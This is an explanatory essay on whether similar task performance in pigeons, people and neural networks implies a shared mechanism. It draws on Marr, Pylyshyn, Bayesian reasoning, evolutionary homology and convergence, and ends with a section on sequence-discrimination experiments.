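# Whether the same task performance shows the same mechanism in animals, people and neural networks

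## Performance, mechanism and levels of description

Comparative psychologists study how different species learn, remember and solve problems, usually by giving them the same task. More recently, researchers have given similar tasks to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples. Whether two subjects with similar scores do the task in the same way depends first on what "the same way" means, and psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have meant several things by it.

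Suppose that a pigeon sees two coloured lights in turn. It gets grain for pecking a key after red-then-green and nothing for pecking after green-then-red. A person learns the same rule with a button, and a small network learns to output 1 for red-then-green and 0 for the reverse. After practice all three are right 95 times in 100, but they may use different mechanisms. The person may remember which colour came first (an order memory), while the pigeon may hold only a fading strength for each colour (a trace memory). The network may use an even simpler method. Only the rewarded sequence ends in green, so a system could score perfectly while ignoring the first light.

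*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that similar graphs of pigeons' and monkeys' performance on matching tasks do not imply similar processes. It also claims that there is virtually no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys, once one allows for the context of testing. These claims are compatible because the two species may use the same processes even though similar scores alone would not show it.

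### Marr's levels and three ways to add

The usual terms for distinguishing such cases come from David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) explains three levels of description using a supermarket cash register. The top level, the computational theory, states what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematically, these conditions define addition. The second level covers how the device represents numbers and the algorithm it applies to them. The third level is the physical device.

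The second level needs to be separate because people can get the same answer by different methods. Suppose three people add 345 to 678 and all get 1,023. The first starts at 678 and counts up 345 times. The second writes the numbers in columns and adds from the right: 5 and 8 make 13, so they write 3 and carry 1; 4, 7 and 1 make 12, so they write 2 and carry 1; and 3, 6 and 1 make 10. The third looks up the answer in a printed table with a row and a column for every number from 0 to 999.

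Their performance, meaning what they achieve on the task, is identical, but their algorithms differ. An algorithm is the series of steps used to do the task, described separately from whatever carries them out. The implementation is what carries them out, such as fingers, neurons or transistors. A mechanism is the set of representations and steps that lead from input to response, described at a stated level of detail. The level of detail matters, as the rest of the example will show.

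The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. Marr suggests that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm that a cash register implements in its wires. He also describes a working machine, built from the wooden construction set Tinkertoys, that runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Algorithms also depend on how information is represented. Column addition suits Arabic numerals because a digit's position gives its power of ten, but Roman numerals have no such columns.

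Marr also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. The column adder who forgets to carry gets 913. A slip in counting gives 1,022 or 1,024, and a misprint in the table could give any number, but only for that one sum. In their work on vision, Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. Evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced the algorithm but kept the computational theory.

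It is not settled how separate the levels are. Marr called them loosely coupled, and in *Vision* (1982) he answered "not really" to the question of whether they are independent, because the choice of algorithm depends partly on the hardware. Brains have far more connections than nerve cells, which favours algorithms that do many things at once, whereas wiring is harder to add in conventional chips. The number of levels also varies, and Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* lists four, with a level of "mechanisms" between algorithm and hardware.

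Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish hardware details that only serve an algorithm from those that limit which algorithms are possible. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon serves any program, whereas finite memory rules some programs out. They argue that most of the constraints in brains come from a few facts, including that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. They concede that this thesis is far from proven. If it is right, there is reason to expect an animal and a network under the same few constraints to arrive at similar algorithms, but the similarity would still have to be demonstrated.

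### One capacity in different bodies

Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the claim that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. In his argument, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain, yet their nervous systems differ greatly. If several physical kinds can realise pain, pain is not identical to any one of them.

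Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in people and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. Chittka, Rossiter and colleagues (2012), in *What is comparable in comparative cognition?*, make much the same point about comparative research in general, that entirely different neural circuitry might produce the same observable capacity.

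Sceptics doubt that genuine cases of multiple realisation are common. Lawrence Shapiro's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a pair of waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. The difference in metal doesn't matter for pulling a cork, so the two are not different realisations of a corkscrew. Shapiro argues more generally that if two systems share their causally relevant properties, they are not really different realisations. If they share few of those properties, little of interest is true of both, beyond "numbingly dull" laws such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

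The pigeon, the person and the network all respond to red-then-green and withhold a response to green-then-red, but this description only restates the task.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whose argument the encyclopedia also reports, identified a different problem. Defenders of multiple realizability often describe psychological states coarsely, so that loosely similar states in different species count as the same, but describe brains finely, so that small differences make the brains count as different. They argue that the mismatch disappears when psychological states and brains are described in equal detail.

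Researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently see. According to Polger, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If the sceptics are right, the experiment does not clearly show a different kind of tissue performing the same function.

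A finer description sometimes reveals more similarity. The hippocampus and the mushroom body are clearly different structures, but the encyclopedia describes work by the philosopher John Bickle, who points to one chain of molecular signals inside nerve cells that helps turn short-term into long-term memory in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Two animals can therefore share a capacity and the chemistry behind it but differ in anatomy, so whether they have "the same mechanism" for memory depends on the level of description.

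### Weak and strong equivalence

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the most useful attempt to specify the level of description for comparisons of behaviour. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. The three adders are weakly equivalent for numbers up to 999, but no two are strongly equivalent.

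Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, pointed out that whether two systems use the same algorithm depends on what counts as a single step. He called this the problem of the level of aggregation. For example, two children may both add in columns, but one remembers that 5 and 8 make 13 while the other counts it out on her fingers. They use the same algorithm if adding up one column is a single step, but different algorithms if the work inside the column counts too.

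Pylyshyn cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people solving problems aloud and warned against describing the process in steps that are too large or too small. A step that is too large may hide the real problem-solving inside it, while steps that are too small look arbitrary because a higher-level plan determines each one.

Pylyshyn wanted a principled way to choose, and he proposed, in part, looking at how the amount of work changes with the input. Counting on by *b* takes *b* steps. Column addition takes about as many steps as the numbers have digits, which is roughly the logarithm of *b* to base 10. Reading a table takes about the same time for any entry, provided the reader can go straight to the right cell. If both numbers are ten times larger, the counter needs 3,450 steps instead of 345, the column adder needs one more column, and the table reader still makes one lookup,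 though in a table of a hundred million cells. Total time is a poor guide to the algorithm because it also depends on how fast each system runs. If two systems run the same algorithm, though, their work should grow with the input in the same way. Pylyshyn called systems that match in this way complexity-equivalent.

Under this test, a series of steps that always takes the same effort can count as one basic operation, but a loop that repeats more often for larger inputs cannot. The child who counts on her fingers takes longer to add 5 and 8 than 5 and 2, so her column sum cannot count as a basic operation, and the two children are not strongly equivalent.

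Pylyshyn himself stated the criterion's limits. Meeting it is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. It is also stricter than many people's idea of an algorithm, because it distinguishes two programs that search the same list in different orders, which many theorists would count as the same algorithm. The criterion also depends on the underlying machine. A computer that can fetch an item by name takes about as long to search a big table as a small one, but a machine that stores everything in a line on a tape needs a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of entries. Saying that a system looks the answer up therefore does not fully describe its mechanism.

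Pylyshyn argues that psychologists can use some kinds of behaviour as evidence about the process that produced others. He is replying to an old objection that, for minds, they can establish only weak equivalence, because they observe only behaviour and weak equivalence is by definition sameness of behaviour. A model should reproduce a person's answer to a sum, for example, but the time the person takes, or what she says while working, is evidence about how she reached the answer. A program that printed the right sum together with a predicted reaction time would not explain the reaction time, because its own steps might not take longer where the person's do.

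Errors can serve as evidence too. Pylyshyn cites BUGGY, a model of children's subtraction based only on their mistakes, which needed many detailed rules to account for errors that had looked random.

Not everyone thinks reaction times and errors are enough to identify a mechanism. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that psychologists cannot choose among competing computational models unless the states in those models correspond systematically to kinds of brain state, so they have to study mental procedures and the brain together. The disagreement is partly about how much reaction times and errors can rule out, which varies from task to task. It is easy to tell counting from column addition this way, but it would be much harder to distinguish two algorithms that slow down and fail in the same places.

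### Networks, circuits and damage

A researcher can look inside an artificial network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training usually starts from random weights. A program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The researcher chooses the task and the measure of error, but nobody writes the steps the trained network follows, so researchers have to work out its algorithm after training.

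Small changes to a task can change the solution a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues in which a network sorts four points into two classes. Each point has three coordinates. The first two indicate the class only in combination, since a point belongs to one class when exactly one of them is high. The third indicates the class by itself, but the gap between its two values may be wide or narrow. The network sorts all four points correctly in both cases, but its solution differs. When the gap is wide, it relies on the third coordinate and needs only two internal units. When the gap is narrow, it uses one unit for each of the four points, which amounts to a small lookup table.

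Two neural network designs matter most for tasks about order. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. If the sequence is red then green, each color changes the state, and the output depends on the final state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each position can use information from earlier positions directly.

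A transformer does this with its attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. One much-studied type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

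A circuit is the set of connected parts that produce a given behaviour, whether neurons in a pigeon or attention heads in a transformer. For a neural network, "implementation" normally means its units and weights, and the chip is one level further down. The same trained network can run on different chips, so multiple realizability is routine in neural network engineering.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers disable it. In an animal this is called a lesion, which can be damage to part of the nervous system or, with newer methods, temporary silencing. In a network it is called an ablation, such as setting a unit's output to zero or fixing it at its average value. Suppose every unit that responds to the first light is ablated in the small network, and the network still gets 95 in 100 right. That would suggest it uses the shortcut of answering by the last colour, provided that no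 other unit carries the same information.

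## The argument from shared performance to shared mechanism

The pigeon, the person and the small network in the earlier example all scored 95 out of 100. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that the person remembers which colour came first, and wants to know what the pigeon does. The tempting argument goes like this:

1. The person gets 95 trials in 100 right.
2. The person does so by remembering which colour came in which position.
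3. The pigeon also gets 95 trials in 100 right.
4. Systems that do equally well on a task use the same mechanism.
5. So the pigeon remembers which colour came in which position.

The two scores are easy to check, but the claim about how the person does the task is less secure than it looks, because people tend to have a flattering picture of how they do things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues that simple, unconscious processes shared with other animals play an unexpected part in human behaviour. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an exaggerated idea of human intelligence. The person in the example might answer from the last colour alone and still believe that she remembers the whole sequence. If the pigeon also used only the last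 colour, the two would share a mechanism, but not the one the researcher credited them with.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that equal performance implies the same mechanism. The claim does not always hold, since three people can add 345 to 678 in three different ways. But without some version of it, a pigeon's test score would not be evidence about its memory.

### The argument as a deduction

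Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this step throughout the research that compares neural networks with brains. They state it as the conditional that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then the model does what humans do. Researchers observe that a model does correlate, and conclude that it does what humans do. This inference is valid because it has the form of modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Guest and Martin object to the conditional. They think nobody would explicitly believe it of anything as complex as a brain, because scientists widely accept that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They find the same pattern in animal research, where researchers conclude from correlated activity in a visual area of monkeys and people that both species draw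 the same distinctions between kinds of object.

How researchers treat failures suggests that they don't really accept that shared performance implies shared mechanism. If it did, a network that lacked the human mechanism could not match human performance. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person notices, and an image-recognition network will label it a gibbon. In that respect the network does not do what humans do. It should follow that the network's judgments of ordinary photographs never correlated with people's, but they did. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs more human-like training or a better design.

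Guest and Martin propose reversing the conditional: if a model does what people do, then it will correlate with data from people. This is much more plausible, but it no longer supports the conclusion. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring from wet grass that it has rained, when a sprinkler could have wet it. Their own example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look identical and tell the same time, although one contains cogs and the other a microchip. Opening one clock reveals nothing about the inside of the other.

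The reversed conditional does let us validly infer a difference in mechanism from a difference in behaviour. This inference is weaker in practice, because a mechanism produces its usual behaviour only under suitable conditions. A pigeon that pecks at random may not be hungry. When chimpanzees failed some tests of whether they understand what others see, researchers often blamed an unnatural set-up or a poor design and kept the hypothesis that they do understand. Philosophers call this problem holist underdetermination, because a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one. The conclusion also depends on the level of description. The panda example shows that the network and the human visual system differ somewhere, but they could still share their early steps.

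One reply is that scientists hardly ever claim to be deducing anything. Guest and Martin agree that deductive rules are the wrong tool for inductive problems, and they note that careful authors use "may" or "suggests" to describe what a match implies, where others write "shows". But they maintain that even probabilistic reasoning must go from mechanism to data. Comparing likelihoods meets this requirement, because it means working out how probable the data would be under each possible mechanism.

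### The argument as a comparison of likelihoods

Let S be the hypothesis that the pigeon shares the person's mechanism, and E a test result. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of S once the result is in:

P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S) ÷ [P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S)]

P(S), the prior, is the probability of a shared mechanism before the test. In an example with invented numbers, the prior is 0.20, and a pigeon passes the colour test with probability 0.9 if it shares the person's mechanism and 0.6 if it does not. Of 1,000 such pigeons, 200 share the mechanism and 180 of those pass, while 480 of the other 800 pass. Of the 660 pigeons that pass, 180 share the mechanism, so a pass raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.27.

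Suppose instead that the researcher records something more specific, such as which sequences the bird confuses, and finds a pattern that has probability 0.8 if the mechanism is shared and 0.1 if it is not. The pattern would appear in 160 of the 200 birds that share the mechanism and 80 of the 800 that do not. The probability of a shared mechanism therefore rises from 0.20 to 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67.

The pattern is stronger evidence than the pass because it is 8 times as probable if the mechanism is shared as if it is not, while the pass is only 1.5 times as probable. This holds even though the pattern is slightly less probable than a pass if the mechanism is shared (0.8 against 0.9). Signature testing applies this reasoning by looking for errors, limits and biases that one mechanism predicts and its rivals do not. A failure on the colour test would also have been more informative than the pass.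 It would occur in 20 of the 200 birds that share the mechanism and 320 of the 800 that do not, reducing the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.20 to about 0.06.

Nobody can measure the 0.6 directly. "Not S" covers every other way of doing the task, including a fading trace of each colour, a response to the last colour alone, and methods that no one has thought of. The figure would be 0.6 if trace memory and the last-colour shortcut made up 60 per cent of the "not S" cases and always succeeded, while every other method failed. A researcher who overlooked the shortcut might put the figure at 0.2, and would then give S a final probability of 0.53 instead of 0.27. This kind of mistake could cause a good deal of overconfidence about animal minds and networks.

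A result that is equally probable under two hypotheses cannot help us choose between them. This is contrastive underdetermination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a major challenge for comparative psychology. The usual rival hypothesis is associative learning, in which an animal comes to link an action with its consequences, or one stimulus with another, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. Some psychologists complain that one can construct an associative explanation for any experimental result after the fact.

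If an explanation based on learned rules can be fitted to any result, that is partly a weakness of the explanation. Chimpanzees may attribute mental states such as seeing to others, or they may have learned a collection of rules about behaviour. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who study apes, object that the rules hypothesis needs a new rule for each experiment. Suppose that hypothesis allows ten possible outcomes and treats them as equally likely. Each then has a probability of 0.1, even if someone can fit a rule to the outcome that occurs. If a competing hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 in advance, the result shifts the odds in its favour by a factor of eight. The objection would no longer hold if the chimpanzees' history made one particular rule likely before the experiment began.

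Adding more tests does not necessarily help. A pigeon that relies on the last colour will pass every test on which the last colour is enough, so after it passes one such test, passing nine more gives almost no further evidence about whether it is using the shortcut. If the ten passes were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would raise a prior of 0.20 to about 0.94.

### Common descent and convergence

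The prior probability that two systems share a mechanism can matter as much as the test. An error pattern with a probability of 0.8 if the mechanism is shared and 0.1 if it is not raises a prior of 0.60 to 0.92, but raises a prior of 0.02 to only 0.14. Researchers therefore need some reason to expect a shared mechanism before they test for one, and when they compare species, that reason usually comes from evolution.

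Two species share a trait by homology if both inherited it from a common ancestor. People and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, and both use tools. If the ancestor's mechanism for handling objects already supported tool use, both lineages could have kept it, and they would use different mechanisms now only if at least one had replaced what it inherited. This is a reason to assign a fairly high prior probability to a shared mechanism, though a weaker one the longer ago the common ancestor lived, because replacement has had more chances to occur. Some philosophers instead define homologous traits as those produced by the same developmental module, a semi-independent unit of growth.

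Convergence is similarity that arose independently under similar demands. Birds, bats and insects all have rigid wings that produce lift, but insect wings are outgrowths of the outer skeleton, bat wings are skin stretched over long fingers, and bird wings are modified forelimbs. The demands of flight explain why the wings are rigid but don't determine the rest of their structure. Convergence is therefore good evidence that two species share a capacity, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

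Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and they avoid going back for worms that have had time to rot. Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. The two lineages separated more than 550 million years ago, so if both have this kind of memory, it probably evolved twice. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues value such distant comparisons because they help to separate the possible causes of an ability. For example, many cephalopods live alone, so if they can reason about cause and effect, the demands of social life are unlikely to explain why. This argument applies only once researchers have established that the species share a capacity, and it doesn't show whether jay and cuttlefish brains carry out the same steps.

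The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence is harder to establish than homology. People who explain a trait by convergence often treat it as the solution to a problem set by the environment, as when memory is said to solve the problem of finding scattered food. Griffiths thinks it unlikely that minds evolved to solve today's problems one at a time. An animal's way of life changes along with its body and brain. If two abilities cannot develop separately, natural selection cannot improve one without affecting the other, so the problems they solve are a single problem in evolutionary terms. To show that two species converged, a researcher would have to know what problem each ancestor faced and what its development and resources allowed. For complex cognitive traits, researchers often know little about either.

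Griffiths has a good case, but homology is a less secure basis for a prior than the comparison suggests. Whether two traits are homologous depends on the level of description. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from a common ancestor, but convergent as wings, because powered flight arose separately in each. The argument can also be circular. If the only evidence that an ancestor had order memory is that its living descendants pass order tests, then the ancestor provides no independent reason to interpret those tests as evidence of order memory. Comparisons of anatomy or development could provide an independent reason.

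### Morgan's canon

For much of the history of comparative psychology, researchers have also used Morgan's canon, a rule of thumb named after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Under the canon, they should prefer the plausible explanation that appeals to the "lower" psychological faculty. If trace memory and order memory both explain the pigeon's score, a researcher following the canon would choose trace memory. With chimpanzees, the canon can conflict with arguments from descent. A biologist who tries to assume as few evolutionary changes as possible may prefer to explain similar behaviour in people and chimpanzees by one inherited mechanism, while someone who follows the canon would explain the chimpanzee's behaviour by a different, lower mechanism.

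One objection to Morgan's canon is that it is often unclear what makes a process "lower". Authors have used the word to distinguish sensation from concepts, reflexes from conscious thought, and associative learning from other kinds. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick also deny that simplicity supports the canon. An explanation can be simpler because it assumes fewer processes, unifies more behaviour or requires fewer evolutionary changes, and these criteria seldom all favour the lower process. Sober argues more generally that simplicity is evidence of truth only given background assumptions about the case at hand. Fitzpatrick rejects any "blanket bias towards endorsing lower explanations". The canon guards against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but denying an ability it has is also a mistake, and logically no more acceptable.

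Morgan's canon is better read as a prior, an estimate of how common a mechanism is likely to be across species, made before testing a particular animal. Good evidence can outweigh it. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a reason for choosing between explanations. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature. Adrian Currie similarly reads the canon as a claim that ancient traits, and traits that evolve easily, are likely to be widespread.

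Irina Mikhalevich has questioned the source of the data needed to support such a prior. Psychologists justify their preference for associative explanations partly by pointing out that associative learning is so widespread across species. But if they also choose the associative explanation whenever the evidence fits another equally well, associative learning will look more widespread than it is. Suppose that in 100 species the evidence fits associative learning and causal reasoning equally well. Psychologists following the usual practice would record 100 cases of associative learning, which a later researcher could cite to justify a strong prior.

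In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner objects that associative and cognitive explanations may not be rivals. He describes the standard practice as a default preference for associative explanations, which makes sense only if an associative process cannot also be cognitive. He tests this with backward blocking. An animal first learns that a light and a tone together lead to food, then experiences the light alone followed by food. Afterwards it responds less to the tone, as if it had concluded that the light was the cause all along. Earlier associative models could not produce this result because they changed the strength of a link only for stimuli present on the trial, and the tone was absent when its link weakened.

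Later associative models reproduced the result by using the earlier pairing of the light and the tone, so psychologists designed a harder version with three stimuli, A, X and B. The animal sees A and X together followed by food, then X and B together followed by food, and then B alone with no food. B evidently doesn't produce food, so X probably does, and A may have contributed nothing. Animals then respond less to A, although A and B never appeared together. The extended comparator hypothesis, an associative model, reproduces this result too, through a series of comparisons among learned associations.

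Buckner argues that a model built from associations may describe, at a lower level, how an animal reasons causally, so this result need not favor association over reasoning. Researchers need to test whether the animal's actual mechanism would fail other tests that causal reasoners pass. His point also affects the likelihood comparison, because Bayes' theorem assumes that S and "not S" exclude each other. If trace memory is one way of building an order memory, for example, it makes no sense to assign 0.20 to one and 0.80 to the other. The researcher first has to say what the trace account implies that the order account rules out.

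### Hard tasks as a substitute for ancestry

A neural network and a pigeon have no common ancestor, so homology gives no reason to expect them to share a mechanism. Any reason to expect this has to come from something like convergence, and the most developed proposal is based on the difficulty of the task.

The idea grew out of research on vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in photographs, without giving it any information about brains. The activity of its last layer predicted almost half of the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, about twice as much as other models did. Yamins and James DiCarlo, whom Elber-Dorozko quotes in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, later suggested that this was because networks of this type seem to have "comparatively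 few qualitatively distinct, efficiently learnable solutions" to such a task. Evolution and training may therefore have arrived at the same solution.

Rosa Cao and Yamins generalized this into the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions are likely to be. They count one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. Many networks could tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but only a few of them could also sort photographs of everyday objects into a thousand categories.

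This definition implies that harder tasks have no more solutions than easier ones, but not that those solutions are more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises this objection in terms of degeneracy, the ability of structurally different systems to do the same job. It argues that a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones. For example, five solutions to an easy task might sit at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on a scale where the distance between two solutions measures how much they differ. The average distance between pairs is 4.4. If a harder task eliminates the middle three solutions, the remaining two are 10 apart.

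The claim that hard tasks make solutions similar therefore needs its own argument. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to supply one in *Contravariance Theory*, with theorems about networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. In the simplest case, a unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The theorems relate two kinds of similarity between networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if, for every input in the task, the activity of each unit in one is a fixed weighted sum of the activities of the units in the other, plus a constant. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one has its own partner in the other, identical apart from scale.

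For example, suppose one network has two units with totals r and g, which can be positive or negative, and another has units with totals r + g and r − g. Each pair can be calculated from the other by adding and subtracting, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. After the bend, the first network's outputs change slope where r or g is zero, while the second network's outputs change slope where r + g or r − g is zero. No linear mixture of the first pair of outputs can reproduce the bends in the second pair, so if the next layers use those bends, they cannot be weakly aligned. Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the bend must therefore have matching units wherever the bend matters to the task.

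This gives a definition of difficulty. Let d be the number of units in a layer, and m the smallest number of bends that the task forces the layer to use. Under the conditions of the theorem, at least a fraction m/d of the units must have matching partners. In a layer of 100 units, the theorem therefore guarantees partners for at least 80 per cent of the units if the task requires 80 bends, but only 2 per cent if it requires two.

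A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, starts from the last layer compared. If two networks are weakly aligned there and contain no redundant units, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, except in cases that have probability zero when the networks' weights are chosen at random. If the alignment is only approximate, the guarantee depends on how much a mismatch can grow with each step back through the layers. If it can double at each step, it can grow 32-fold over five steps. The formula squares this factor, so the allowance for mismatched units becomes 1,024 times larger.

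Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. But their theorem starts from networks whose final layers are already linearly related on every input, a much stronger condition than getting 95 per cent of the answers right. It also assumes minimal networks. They acknowledge that nobody has established how close brains or trained networks are to minimal, though they speculate that minimal circuits would help brains save energy. They also leave open whether training steers networks towards the exceptional cases. In support of their conclusion, they cite a finding that recurrent networks develop more similar internal dynamics on harder tasks, even as their weights become more different. Against this, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal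 structures for a single task.

Many tasks about order are easy. Telling red-then-green from green-then-red involves only two sequences and two answers, and a subject can succeed by responding to the last colour. The principle predicts many different solutions to a task this easy, so it gives little reason for a high prior that two systems that succeed share a mechanism. Yamins and Nayebi recommend that neuroscientists use complex, natural tasks. That might raise the prior, but comparative psychologists prefer simple tasks because they make it easier to control what an animal can use to get the answer.

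### Why origins still matter

Elber-Dorozko raises a different problem, that the task in the experiment may not be the one that shaped the brain. In her example, a scientist who has never seen a light bulb before notices that it gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain how. The radiator also warms up when connected to electricity and emits heat just as well, but it is a poor model of the bulb. The bulb gives off heat because its designers wanted light and passed a current through a thin wire inside a glass tube. Someone optimising a device only for heat has no reason to arrive at that design.

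She applies the same reasoning to chess. People can play it, but their brains did not evolve to do so, and she thinks it would be astonishing if the brain's computations resembled those of a program built only for chess. An ability can be a side effect of other abilities, and some abilities are too specific or too broad to have been optimised for directly.

Two systems with different histories can arrive at the same mechanism, and Elber-Dorozko does not claim otherwise. Their origins are only one kind of evidence about whether they did. A difference in origins lowers the prior for a shared mechanism but does not change the formula above.

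Her argument seems relevant to laboratory tasks about order. Pigeons did not evolve to peck a key after seeing red and then green, so the mechanism they use presumably serves some other purpose in ordinary life. In a small network that learns only this task, the mechanism has no other purpose, so the network is like the radiator. Researchers could first train a network on something closer to a pigeon's ordinary problems and then test it on the colours. This would help if they knew what those problems were, which again raises Griffiths's doubts about convergence.

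### Networks trained on human text

Language models are an unusual case because they are trained largely to predict text that people wrote. This training directly rewards human-like output, so such output is likely whether or not the model works the way people do.

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, describe a "gaming problem" in tests for sentience, the capacity to have feelings. To find out whether an animal feels pain, researchers look for behavioural markers, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid an injury. A crab that tends its wound cannot be imitating descriptions of pain, because it has never encountered any. A language model has processed an enormous number of them, and could produce fitting words about pain without feeling anything. A model can game a test in this sense without any intention to deceive, as long as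 its training data contain the behaviour that the test treats as a marker.

The same problem affects inferences about mechanism, including inferences from errors. Some children who are learning to subtract take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top, so they answer 45 to 52 − 17. This error is good evidence that a child is using this faulty procedure. But books for teachers describe the error, and a language model might answer 45 because it learned from such a description what a struggling pupil would write.

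In the earlier example, an error pattern with probability 0.8 under a shared mechanism and 0.1 otherwise raised the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.20 to 0.67. If training on human text would produce the pattern with probability 0.7 even without a shared mechanism, the same observation raises that probability only from 0.20 to 0.22.

This removes support for a shared mechanism but isn't evidence against one. Defenders of language models can point out that imitating an ability sometimes requires having it. A system that has to predict the next number in millions of worked sums may do best by learning to add, much as the contravariance principle would suggest. But as with the three adders, correct answers would not show that it adds the way people do.

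One response is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed tests of machine consciousness for systems that have had no access to human discussions of the subject. For order tasks, researchers can at least invent new sequences, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. But a model that has learned what kinds of mistakes people make can still reproduce them on new sequences. Researchers can also look for errors that a model makes and people do not. Because training favours human-like text, imitation is unlikely to explain such errors, and a difference in mechanism becomes more likely. Small networks trained from scratch on coloured lights have no human text to imitate, though they can still find shortcuts.

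Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues look inside the system instead. They drew up a list of indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness and asked whether AI systems have them. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mind has a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once. Training a model to predict text rewards its output, not the presence of such a store, so imitation is a much less likely explanation if researchers find one. The approach is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and a system's design may not reveal what the trained system does.

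Researchers who compare mechanisms for order could likewise look for an internal state that records position separately from the item in that position. The likelihood comparison also applies to this evidence. If every method of reproducing a long sequence must track position, finding a position signal in both a person and a model is little better evidence for a shared mechanism than their equal scores were. The signal could help distinguish candidate mechanisms only if its details differed between them.

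## Sequence discrimination in animals and people

A pigeon can pass the red-then-green test by attending only to the last light. Researchers can prevent this by adding two more sequences, red-red and green-green. Psychologists call this kind of task sequence discrimination. The two stimuli, usually written A and B, can be any pair, such as two coloured lights or a high and a low tone. The subject gets one sequence on each trial and should respond after AB but not after BA, AA or BB. A bird that attends only to the last stimulus will wrongly respond to BB, and one that attends only to the first will wrongly respond to AA.

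People find it very easy to tell sequences of stimuli apart, and other animals find it surprisingly hard. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collated 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one of them, pigeons needed 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85 per cent correct. When Ghirlanda and colleagues gave people the same task, the people passed 95 per cent within 25 trials per sequence. Finches needed 300 to 800 trials per sequence to reach 80 to 90 per cent on problems that people learned in 6 to 8 trials, even when the stimuli were syllables of finch song. Macaques reached only 70 per cent after 400 trials per sequence on a problem where people reached 90 per cent after 30.

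Ghirlanda and colleagues included an experiment only if the animals could easily identify its stimuli and could easily learn the same kind of response to single stimuli, so the stimuli were probably not what made the task difficult. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials, but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart.

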